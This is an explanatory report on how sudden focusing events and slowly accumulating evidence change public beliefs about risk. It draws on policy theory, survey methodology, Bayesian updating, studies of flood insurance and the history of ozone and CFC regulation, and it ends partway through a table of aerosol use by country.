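# Sudden events and slow evidence: what changes public beliefs about risk

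## What counts as a focusing event, and what can it change?

People often come to accept a hazard years or decades after scientists first describe it. Epidemiologists linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, well before most smokers believed it. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could thin the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported a hole in it. Some hazards draw relatively little public interest even after experts have documented them thoroughly. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) lists indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and a carcinogen in peanut butter as examples.

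When the public does accept that a risk is real, popular history usually credits one dramatic event. The rival explanation is that many findings, reports and experiences gradually accumulate, none of which attracts wide attention alone. Choosing between the two explanations requires careful definitions, because "the public woke up" can mean several different things, which pollsters measure with different questions.

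### From Kingdon to Birkland

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He had interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn why government takes up some problems and not others. He found that bad statistics are often not enough and that problems "need a little push". This push can come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a costly medical imaging machine that came to stand for the rising price of health care.

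That is a loose category. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, needed a stricter definition that he could apply to each of the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents he compared in *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997). *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his five-part definition in full.

A focusing event must be sudden. An earthquake qualifies, and so does a hurricane that gives a few days' notice, but a gradual rise in unemployment does not. The event must also be relatively rare, because specialists learn little from one more accident of a type that keeps happening. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss or a discovery can count even if nobody has yet died. The harm must fall, or be liable to fall, on a definable area or "community of interest". Kingdon compared planes with cars. Flying is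 safer per mile, but the deaths in a plane crash happen in one place at one time. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", which makes it hard to keep quiet.

The definition is strict enough that COVID-19 clearly met only the requirement of harm when DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against it. The pandemic was rare, but it was less sudden than an earthquake, it was global rather than confined to one area, and officials knew about it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, the *New York Times* first covered it on January 6, and heavy coverage began only in February and March. Yet the pandemic dominated the agenda of Congress and coverage in the *Times* more than SARS, Ebola or any recent influenza had. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that sudden events and slowly worsening indicators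 lie on a continuum. When case counts climb fast enough, people start to treat the whole climb as a single event. Sudden events can also accumulate. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods in which one disaster alone tended not to open the way to new policy, while an accumulation of them did.

Birkland's definition refers to *potential* focusing events. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) explains that nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects appear, over about two years. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to test whether such events change minds. If only the events that changed minds count as focusing events, then focusing events change minds by definition. Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying events by what anyone could have observed at the time, and by including those that didn't change minds.

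In this report, a focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time and that reveals actual or possible harm, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion. This definition drops Birkland's requirement that the harm have a location, because ozone depletion, one of the best-known cases, doesn't threaten any particular place.

### Accidents, discoveries, experiences and demonstrations

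The events that people usually credit with changing minds fall into four kinds, and only accidents fit Birkland's criteria well.

| Kind | Example | Sudden? | What it reveals | Who learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Actual harm, and the possibility of more | Almost everyone within days, though Soviet officials knew first |
| Discovery | The ozone hole, 1985 | The report was; the thinning took years | Possible harm | Specialists first, then officials and the public |
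| Personal experience | A heat wave | Partly; forecasters see it coming | Actual harm, in one region | Each person directly, and others through the news |
| Demonstration of a new capability | ChatGPT, 2022 | The release was; use spread over weeks | What a technology can do, with any harm left to inference | Public and policymakers more or less together |

Birkland would object to the bottom half of this table. He proposes dropping Kingdon's symbols and personal experiences because they have no definable time and place. He is also wary of counting scientific breakthroughs and technological changes as events, as some colleagues do, since these may look abrupt but tend to build over time. His concern is fair for ChatGPT, because language models had been improving for years before its release. But it applies equally to the ozone hole, which had been forming for years before anyone reported it.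 The relevant date for a study of beliefs is when people found out.

Personal experience needs a different adjustment, because Kingdon had in mind a legislator who takes up a cause after their own illness or bereavement. For public opinion, the citizen's own experience matters, and it can raise or lower concern. Kasperson and colleagues note that experience of floods and tornadoes tends to alarm people, while experience of driving tends to reassure them because most trips end safely. Demonstrations are somewhat similar, since seeing a machine do something new can impress people or frighten them.

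Most research on focusing events concerns accidents, attacks and natural disasters, as do all four event types in Birkland's 1997 book. Atkeson and Maestas's *Catastrophic Politics* lists fifteen catastrophes between 1986 and 2010 that led the NBC evening news on at least six days in their first two weeks. Chernobyl led on eight days and the attacks of September 11, 2001 on all fourteen. Findings about how the public reacts to events therefore come largely from destructive events, and they may not apply to a discovery such as the ozone hole or a product launch such as ChatGPT.

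### Belief, worry, salience and policy support

An event can change four things in a person's mind, and they do not have to move together.

Risk belief is what a person thinks about whether a hazard exists, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Pollsters measure it by asking, for example, whether smoking causes lung cancer. By the late 1980s, large majorities of Americans answered yes. In the same period, Kasperson and colleagues listed smoking among the hazards that stirred little interest, so in this case belief had risen without raising public concern.

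Worry is how troubled a person says they are. Someone who flies the week after a plane crash may estimate the same odds of dying as they did a month earlier, yet feel more worried. A survey would detect that change only if it asked about worry as well as probability.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks about or votes on. The standard measure is an open question about the most important problem facing the country. In Kingdon's interviews, transport specialists mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and two aircraft had collided over San Diego the previous autumn. The specialists had known for years that planes sometimes crash, so the accidents probably made the subject more salient without much changing their estimates of the danger.

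Policy support is approval of a measure against the hazard, such as a ban or a rule. It can change even when beliefs about the hazard stay the same. Baumgartner and Jones explain how in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. A complicated decision has many sides, and people attend to only a few of them. When their attention shifts to a neglected side, they can reverse their position without changing their mind about any of the particulars. A voter who starts to think about fuel bills may come to favor a nuclear plant while still believing that a meltdown is as likely as before.

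A surge in news coverage, or in the number of people who name an issue as the country's top problem, is evidence of salience, though writers often present it as evidence that an event convinced people of something. Showing that an event changed beliefs requires asking people the same question about their beliefs before and after it.

### Theories of attention

The best-known theories in this area were mostly built to explain attention and government agendas.

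The oldest of them is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described in *Up and Down with Ecology* as having five stages. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Then a dramatic series of events, or something else, leads to "alarmed discovery" and optimism that society can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people realize what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem, such as the cars that produce smog. In the fourth, they become discouraged, threatened or bored, and their interest declines. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

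Downs thought this cycle applies only to problems that hurt a minority badly, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and cannot keep the public excited for long. He also argued that a problem almost always gets more attention on average after the cycle than it did before its discovery, partly because the agencies and programs set up during the excitement outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for the pattern in government organizations and found that their activity peaks at the same time as public concern or just after.

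Punctuated equilibrium, a theory by the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, describes how policy changes. Most policies hardly change for long stretches. Every push for change meets a counter-push, which Baumgartner and Jones compare to the working of a thermostat, and a small circle of insiders shares a favorable picture of what the policy is for. Occasionally the process reverses and policy changes abruptly, with each change making the next more likely as people copy one another or turn together to a side of the issue they had been ignoring. A shock can set this off, but so can a slower loss of the favorable picture. Birkland reports that, according to Baumgartner and Jones, the closed circle that ran American nuclear policy had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often credit for the collapse.

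The social amplification of risk comes closest to a theory of belief. Kasperson and colleagues asked why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause an uproar while some serious ones do not. In their account, news of a hazard passes through "stations" (scientists, agencies, reporters, activists, friends), each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. The response depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it carries. The social effects then spread, sometimes well beyond whoever caused the hazard. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rival's trouble, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

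The most useful idea here from Kasperson and colleagues is signal value, meaning how much people infer from an event about future harm, apart from the damage it did. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few outside the victims' circle, since people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology. Kasperson and colleagues list a report that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying ozone among events with potentially high signal value, and they interpret its message as the emergence of a new and possibly catastrophic risk. But they called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it could ever predict which events would be amplified.

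Atkeson and Maestas pointed out that policy scholars had long treated catastrophes as a general class, while public opinion researchers had studied Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion, Columbine and Hurricane Katrina separately, with no overall account of how disasters lead people to revise old opinions or form new ones. They developed a framework to try to fill this gap, mainly for attitudes to government and for whom people blame. Whether a disaster convinces people that a hazard is real, or more likely than they had thought, is a separate question.

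### Telling a spike from a step or a slope

Opinion about a hazard can change in three shapes: a spike (a jump that fades), a step (a jump that lasts) and a slope (a steady drift). Downs's cycle, for instance, amounts to a large spike in attention that leaves a small step behind. If an event happens at time 0, and $y(t)$ is the percentage of people who hold some belief at time $t$, a simple description of all three together is

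$$y(t) = a + bt \quad \text{before the event}, \qquad y(t) = a + bt + c + d\,e^{-t/k} \quad \text{after it.}$$

Here $b$ is the slope, $c$ the step, $d$ the height of the spike and $k$ the time it takes to fade. Two polls are not enough to estimate the equation's five unknowns. If belief has been rising by half a point a month for years, polls taken a year before and a year after an accident will differ by twelve points even if the accident changed nobody's mind. Separating the slope, step and spike requires several polls before the event, to establish the slope, and several afterwards, to see whether a jump persists.

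The most common source of such readings is the repeated cross-section, in which a pollster puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. A long series with constant wording is the best way to see the shape of a trend, but it cannot show which people changed their minds. A belief that rises from 60 to 70 percent over twenty years may reflect persuasion or cohort replacement, in which younger people replace older ones and nobody changes their mind. The trend can also stay flat while thousands of people change their minds in opposite directions.

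Comparing samples taken before and after an event can also produce errors. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, prove that the bias in the simple difference between two such samples is the sum of four terms. First, the samples may contain different sorts of people, for example if an accident makes anxious people more willing to answer a pollster. Second, other things may have changed between the two dates. Third, people may have seen the event coming and adjusted beforehand, which matters for a scheduled announcement but hardly at all for an earthquake. Fourth, people may misreport their views differently afterwards, and there is evidence that violent, threatening events make respondents more likely to give the socially approved answer. Matching the samples by quotas for characteristics such as age and sex can reduce the bias, but under some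 conditions increases it. A rolling cross-section, which spreads interviews randomly over the days of a survey, reduces the differences between samples but does not quite remove them.

A panel re-interviews the same people, so it can show individuals changing their minds and rules out cohort replacement over the period it covers. But people remember the questionnaire, and if they tend to repeat their earlier answers, the panel will understate the effect of whatever happened in between. Bertoli and colleagues propose a modified panel, the "dual randomized survey", for cases in which answering once could affect the second set of answers. A panel with one wave on each side of an event cannot separate the event's effect from that of everything else that happened between the waves, and two waves reveal no more about the shape of the change than two polls do. The panel must also have started before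 the event, which is difficult to arrange when nobody expected it.

Occasionally an unexpected event happens during a survey, and researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández reviewed more than 40 studies that do this. Their own example is the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on January 7, 2015, which happened while interviewers for the European Social Survey were asking French residents how satisfied they were with their government. Because the two groups answered the same questionnaire within a short period, far less else had time to change than between surveys taken further apart.

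The comparison rests on two assumptions. The first is that the two groups' circumstances differ only because of the event. The attack in Nice in 2016 came on Bastille Day, so the national holiday might have contributed to any shift in political attitudes. Even without such a coincidence, researchers measure the combined effect of the event and the speeches, policies and coverage that followed it. The second assumption is that the date of a person's interview is as good as random. This often fails, because interviewers finish one region before they start the next, or leave the people who are hardest to reach until last. Muñoz and colleagues also warn that where opinion is already drifting, splitting the data at an arbitrary date will often produce a statistically significant "effect" in the direction of the drift, so a gradual trend can be mistaken for a sudden change. One check is to split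 the pre-event interviews at a date when nothing happened and see whether an effect appears there too.

Even a clean result of this type covers only the rest of the fieldwork, usually a few weeks. It can show that an event changed people's views, but not whether those views had changed back by the following year, so it can't distinguish a temporary spike from a lasting step. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores combining the method with panel data, which would help if the panel continued long enough.

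The design also suits some events better than others. An explosion happens at a precise time. A heat wave affects a limited region, so researchers can compare hot places with cool ones in the same week. ChatGPT reached different people over weeks and months, so no single date separates those who had seen it from those who had not. For hazards that became famous before the 1990s, the surviving data are mostly cross-sectional surveys taken months or years apart, often with different wording. With so few surveys, a sudden change in beliefs can look the same as a rapid but gradual one.

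## How far should one event move a person's estimate of a risk?

Anyone who says that the public overreacted to an accident, or was slow to accept a body of research, is assuming some standard for how far the evidence should have changed people's beliefs. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The rule applies in the same way whether the evidence arrives in a day or over decades.

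### Ten small findings or one large event

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that a hazard is real has odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

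Suppose ten independent studies each report a result that is 1.6 times as probable if the hazard is real as if it is not. None is strong evidence alone, but together they multiply the odds by $1.6^{10}$, or about 110. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 110 to 99, which raises the person's estimate from 1% to about 53%. A single event with a likelihood ratio of 110 would raise it by the same amount.

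The small findings are equally strong, but they raise the estimate slowly at first and then faster. The first one raises it from 1% to 1.6%, and after five it is still just under 10%. The next five raise it to 53%, and five more would raise it to 92%. When polls are few, the steep middle of this rise can look like a sudden jump even if the evidence arrived steadily.

The slow start also makes the early findings easy to dismiss. Someone who ignores a change of half a percentage point is only slightly wrong, but someone who dismisses all ten findings still puts the risk at 1% when the evidence justifies 53%. The same person would probably notice the single large event. So if shocks have any special effect on beliefs, it must come from attention, trust, memory, or doubts about whether the findings are independent.

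Those doubts can be quite reasonable. Imagine a person who sees a one-in-ten chance that the whole field is biased, in the sense that its researchers would have produced the same ten alarming results whether or not the hazard was real. The combined likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{110}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 110} \approx 9.2$$

and the estimate rises only to about 8.5%. Further studies from the same field could never push it past 9.2%, however many there were. An accident that anyone can see does not depend on trusting the researchers, so it gets around this ceiling. It might also settle the doubt about them. If the accident persuades this person that the researchers were unbiased, the ten old studies are suddenly worth their full 110, and the estimate jumps to at least 53%. Observers would credit the accident, although much of the evidence was years old.

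People can also make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence more than once. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pointed out that redundant information tends to make people more confident in a prediction, even though independent information would make the prediction more accurate. Someone who reads ten newspaper reports of one study may feel they have seen more than one finding.

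### One accident and many quiet years

Often the dispute is about how frequently something happens, since everyone already agrees that it can. Nobody doubts that a nuclear reactor can have a serious accident. The standard way to model this assumes that accidents happen at random at some unknown average rate (a Poisson process) and describes a person's uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution. That distribution has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which work as if the person had already watched $a$ accidents happen in $b$ reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Their estimate of the rate is $a/b$. After $n$ accidents in a further $T$ reactor-years, it becomes

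$$\frac{a+n}{b+T}$$

Suppose three people all expect one accident per 10,000 reactor-years but differ greatly in how confident they are in that estimate. The numbers are hypothetical. The last two columns give each person's new estimate, in accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

| Confidence | Prior ($a$; $b$) | After one accident in 4,000 reactor-years | After none in 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
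| Low | 0.1; 1,000 | 2.2 (up 120%) | 0.2 (down 80%) |
| Medium | 1; 10,000 | 1.43 (up 43%) | 0.71 (down 29%) |
| High | 10; 100,000 | 1.06 (up 6%) | 0.96 (down 4%) |

An event should change a person's estimate most when they had little evidence about the risk beforehand. The same accident can more than double one person's estimate and barely change another's, even when both have followed the rule exactly. The size of a reaction therefore can't show by itself that someone panicked or was complacent.

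A quiet period is also evidence of safety, but only in proportion to the exposure, $T$. If 400 reactors are running, they accumulate 4,000 reactor-years in ten years, while 40 reactors would take a century. If the operators switch the reactors off, $T$ stops increasing. For the same reason, it is hard to infer safety from a quiet period during a slowdown of AI development.

In the table, the accident raises each person's estimate by more than the quiet period lowers it. This is rational because the quiet period was the more likely outcome. The person with medium confidence, for example, would have given it a probability of about 71%. Even ideal reasoners will therefore tend to show sudden jumps in concern, separated by long, gradual declines. Evidence that real people overreact must show that their jumps are too big or their declines too fast.

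This arithmetic also helps to explain why a small reactor accident can have more signal value than a deadly train wreck. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who did much to develop the idea of signal value, argued that it is highest for hazards that people find unfamiliar and dread. In the model, an unfamiliar hazard has a small $b$, so one accident may be most of the record. An accident can also make people doubt the record. If it reveals a design flaw that many reactors share, or shows that the operators misunderstood their own plant, years of running without an accident were weaker evidence than they had seemed, and a confident person has reason to update more like an unconfident one. The effect of dread is harder to justify this way, because how bad an accident would be is separate from how often accidents happen.

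Rogers (1997), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*, applied similar reasoning to people who live near hazardous plants. Nearly all their experience of the plant is of days when nothing went wrong, so one accident should add little. A proposed plant has no such record of uneventful days, and most of what people hear about it is negative. Rogers surveyed residents of two Texas towns in the spring of 1992 and re-interviewed them a year later. Between the two surveys, a chemical plant caught fire in Odessa. Residents of La Porte had been through a long fight over a proposed incinerator. Rogers expected the argument in La Porte to change minds more than the fire in Odessa, partly because research on learning suggests that a single rare stimulus produces less learning than a repeated one. He concluded that the social processes that keep public attention on a risk matter at least as much as its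 physical and psychological features.

### How people weigh weak and strong evidence

In laboratory experiments, people give too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. They varied the mix of suits so that the card ranged from almost worthless to nearly conclusive as evidence. Almost everyone revised their estimate in the right direction, but participants treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was and underused strong evidence. The same errors appeared among basketball fans estimating a team's chances during a hypothetical game, and in sports betting and stock option markets.

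In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the card results. If $S$ is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people on average behave as if it were

$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

If people treated news as they treat cards, the formula implies that they would treat each finding in the example above, with a ratio of 1.6, as if its ratio were 1.64. Ten such findings, taken one at a time, would move a person from 1% to about 59%. They would treat the single event, with a ratio of 110, as if its ratio were about 17, which would move the same person only to about 15%. The estimate for the single event may well stretch the formula beyond the evidence that the participants saw. On these figures, slow evidence would change people's estimates much more than sudden events would.

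The important difference is probably that the participants had to look at every card, whereas a smoker doesn't have to read the seventh study of lung cancer. Augenblick and colleagues state that their theory assumes people pay attention, and that it can fail when people ignore very weak information. Participants also reacted too little to the number of signals when the experimenters showed them several together.

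Tversky and Kahneman had described a similar error. In one of their problems, two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one color and a third are another. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws twelve red and eight white. Most people feel that the first sample is the better evidence that the urn is mostly red, but the odds are 8 to 1 after the first sample and 16 to 1 after the second. The evidence for a slowly established hazard usually resembles the second sample, with many results, a fair number of which count against it. So it may persuade people less than a short, consistent run of bad news that is weaker evidence.

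Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) varied the cost of information and how far people overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs. People responded less to information when it was costlier and when they were more overconfident. An overconfident person acts as if they had the high-confidence prior in the table when their experience justifies only the low one. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) traces both overreaction and underreaction to limited attention. People who neglect one feature of the evidence overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as with the cards, but people who neglect several features can overreact to both. A disaster has many more features than a playing card, so the card results do not rule out overreaction to a disaster.

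### What comes easily to mind

Availability is the best-known explanation of why vivid events might have too much influence. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) proposes that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but other things also affect recall. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters.

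For accidents, Tversky and Kahneman relied more on common experience than on experiments. They wrote that many people will have noticed that a crash seems more likely for a while after they see an overturned car by the road. They also suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely. An overturned car is some evidence that the road is dangerous, but the film is almost no evidence about the risk of war. Studios would be about as likely to make it in a safe world as in a dangerous one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

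A sudden event can raise people's estimate of a risk because it comes to mind easily, an effect known as availability. Seeing a house burn probably affects people more than reading about a fire in the paper, and recent examples are easier to recall than old ones, so the effect should fade as the memory does. But vivid experience can also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about.

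### Chernobyl and radon

The economists Smith and Michaels tested whether Bayesian learning could explain how Americans' beliefs about the health risks of nuclear plants changed between 1984 and 1986, a period that included the Chernobyl accident. By Rogers's account, they concluded that the model did not clearly explain the change. People seemed to confuse the fact that an accident had happened with how severe it was. The test was not very clean, because it relied on people's recollections of their earlier beliefs, and the accident may have influenced those recollections.

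Bayesian learning better described how people responded to information about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Smith and Johnson (1988), in *How Do Risk Perceptions Respond to Information?*, surveyed Maine households that had received information about the radon in their homes and water. A modified Bayesian model described how they revised their beliefs, and those who took steps to reduce their exposure reported lower risk afterwards. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a radon reading applies to a person's own house. An American who heard about Chernobyl had to judge how relevant an accident at a Soviet reactor was to a nearby American one, and reasonable people could assign that evidence very different likelihood ratios.

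Perceived severity can also fall after a real accident. Lindell and Perry (1990), in *Effects of the Chernobyl Accident on Public Perceptions*, questioned 69 residents of southwestern Washington state about an accident at a nuclear plant, five months before Chernobyl and one month after it. After Chernobyl, the residents had lower expectations that such an accident would give them cancer or cause genetic damage, and Lindell and Perry concluded that a major accident can reduce the sense of threat. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, also with a small sample, found that people rated nuclear power as more dreaded but less severe after the accident. People may have learned from the news that the accident was less bad than what they had imagined. Both samples are too small to show much about the public as a whole, for which national polls taken after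 nuclear accidents are better evidence.

### Why reactions to floods fade

Flood insurance records provide a much better test, because they show what people did each year and don't rely on their memory of what they used to think. Ordinary American home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners must decide every year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, and a flood does not raise it, so a change in the number of policies should mostly reflect a change in how likely people think a flood is.

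In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) compared the number of flood insurance policies per person before and after floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. His main data covered 1990 to 2007 and counties with 93% of the US population. He controlled for fixed differences between communities and for statewide changes in each year. Policies per person showed no trend before a flood, rose by 8% in the year of the flood, and peaked the next year at 9% above their earlier level. They then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The pattern repeated when a second flood hit the same community.

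An ideal reasoner's estimate would also jump after a flood and then decline, so Gallagher had to test the size of these changes. He simulated homeowners who knew about every declared flood in their county since 1958 and gave each one equal weight. In general, their estimates jumped less than real insurance purchases did and then fell more slowly. With decades of records available, real homeowners should have resembled the confident person in the table, but they behaved more like someone with little experience.

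Television produced a similar effect in communities that had not flooded. In those that shared a television market with a flooded community, purchases rose by about a third as much. Some were hundreds of miles from the flood, but the increase did not depend on distance or on whether the flooded county had a similar flood history. Both should have mattered if viewers were working out what the flood implied for their own homes. It seems more likely that the coverage reminded them that floods happen.

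The decline is harder to explain. Giving old floods less weight would be sensible if the risk had changed since, but Gallagher found little to justify it. The official flood maps had hardly changed, one year's floods did not help to predict the next year's, and engineers had finished most large flood defenses before 1980. Homeowners may have believed that old floods were less relevant, but for this period they would have been mistaken. Discounting old floods is more reasonable where a warming climate is changing how often floods happen.

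Newcomers could produce the same decline even if nobody forgets. If people know only about the floods that happened while they lived in a place, fewer residents will know about a past flood as people move away and others replace them, which is a local version of cohort replacement. Gallagher put average migration at 5.5% of a county's residents a year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, that would replace about 40% of them in nine years. He found that a model with this much turnover and no forgetting could match the insurance figures under many of the starting assumptions he tried. Purchases also fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones. But counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly, and Gallagher could not see whether lapsed policies belonged to people who had moved.

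The remaining explanation is forgetting, or the closely related possibility that old floods no longer come easily to mind. Gallagher modeled this by multiplying the weight of every past year by a constant $\delta$, slightly below 1, each time another year passes. If $\delta$ is 0.9, for example, a person's total experience can never exceed the equivalent of ten years, however long they live by the river. Each new flood therefore still shifts their estimate of the risk substantially, and the effect then fades. Models with $\delta$ below 1 always fitted best. The most likely explanation is a mixture of forgetting and newcomers, but the data can't show how much each contributes.

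The time over which evidence arrives also seems to matter. In a 2014 summary of his research, Gallagher contrasted floods with another economist's study of a cluster of cancer cases, where a full Bayesian model did fit people's behavior. The cancer cases all came within three years, while a flood record covers several decades. Homeowners made poor use of the older flood information even though detailed risk maps summarized it.

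Forgetting weakens the effect of a single event more than that of slow evidence. Suppose all evidence loses a tenth of its remaining weight each year (on the logarithmic scale). The event with a likelihood ratio of 110 raises a person's estimate from 1% to 53%, but if nothing renews it, the estimate falls to 5% after ten years. A person who gets one small finding a year, each with a ratio of 1.6, reaches only 18% after ten findings, but their estimate keeps climbing towards 53% if the findings continue. In the terms used for opinion trends, the event produces a spike and the findings produce a slope. The event produces a step only if something keeps reminding people of it.

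Later research on floods is broadly consistent with this. *InsurAgent* (2025), a paper that uses a language model to simulate insurance decisions, reviews studies in which a flood's effect on insurance purchases typically fades within a few years. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that only 18% of properties in the official high-risk areas have federal flood insurance. House prices can respond to a single disaster. After Hurricane Sandy, undamaged homes in New York's flood zones sold for up to 8% less than homes in safer areas. But *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025), a study of the Italian housing market, argues that where sellers need not disclose flood risk, buyers rely on the memory of major floods, and prices respond only after repeated floods have built up enough awareness.

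## Did the ozone hole persuade people, or had earlier science already done so?

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Many Americans turned away from spray cans in the mid-1970s, when the danger to this protective layer was still only a prediction. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, which in popular history is how people learned of the danger. British campaigners did not launch a boycott of spray cans until 1988. The best evidence for the hole's influence concerns the tightening of the ozone treaty after 1987, and the hole's effect on public beliefs is much harder to show.

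### Spray cans before the hole

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing destroys the gases in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction. *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, a Resources article from the time, estimated that each molecule of chlorine destroys about 10,000 molecules of ozone.

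Scientists estimated that past emissions had removed about 0.5% of the world's ozone, but no instrument could yet confirm the loss because natural swings of up to 5% in either direction would have hidden it.

The idea that CFCs could damage the ozone layer reached the public quickly. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for a ban on spray cans that used CFCs. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reported a Harvard forecast that the layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years at current rates of use. A character in the sitcom *All in the Family* told his wife that her hair spray was destroying the ozone. In 1975 the manufacturer SC Johnson dropped CFCs and advertised the change in the *New York Times*.

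World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but Resources reported that it fell by about 15% from 1974 to 1975 and attributed the drop to bad publicity. The whole drop took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have fallen by roughly 30%.

Shoppers did not cause all of this decline. CFC use also fell when companies switched to other gases, even if customers kept the same habits, and the United States was in recession. *Aerosols and Alternatives* (Roberts, 1983), a doctoral thesis sponsored by SC Johnson's British subsidiary, found that American production of aerosol cans had peaked in 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland's paper. Part of the later fall may therefore have continued an existing trend.

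Regulators acted after sales had fallen. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory, and its best estimate was that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. It advised that waiting two years for better data would do little harm, but within a month federal agencies began to announce plans for a phase-out. In 1977 they ordered warning labels, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission hoped would encourage people to cut back voluntarily. The ban on nonessential aerosols followed in 1978, seven years before anyone reported an ozone hole.

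It is harder to tell what Americans believed at this point, because Gallup's regular series on ozone begins in 1989. Sales figures are a substitute, but they don't measure what share of people had heard of the theory or thought it was true. Switching from spray cans was also easy because, as Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance*, roll-on deodorants and pump sprays already existed. Someone who thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that spray cans would lead to more skin cancer could sensibly buy a roll-on. The fall in sales therefore suggests that many people took the warning seriously, but not that it fully convinced them.

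Attention faded after the ban. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites a United Nations history that found very few news stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. The *New York Times* ran about 20 in 1982. In every other year of the period, ten leading newspapers together ran fewer than that. The science also became less alarming for a while, and a 1982 Academy report suggested that the threat was smaller than earlier estimates. This decline in attention resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public excitement passes but the laws and habits it produced remain.

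### Why the same theory had less effect in Europe

Europeans could read the same papers in the 1970s, but many kept buying aerosols. Roberts estimated how many cans people used per person each year before and after the mid-1970s.

| Country | Cans per person per year, 1970–75 | 1975–80 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.6 | 9.7 | −23% |
| Canada | 7.3 | 5.9 | −19% |
| Sweden | 3.5 | 2.4 | −31% |
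| Norway | 4.6 | 3.6 | −22% |
| Switzerland | 8.6 | 6.9 | −20% |
| France | 4.6 | 3.8 | −17% |
| West Germany | 6.4 | 6.6 | +3% |
| United Kingdom | 6.7 | 9.6 | +43% |
| Italy | 2.9 | 4.3 | +48% |

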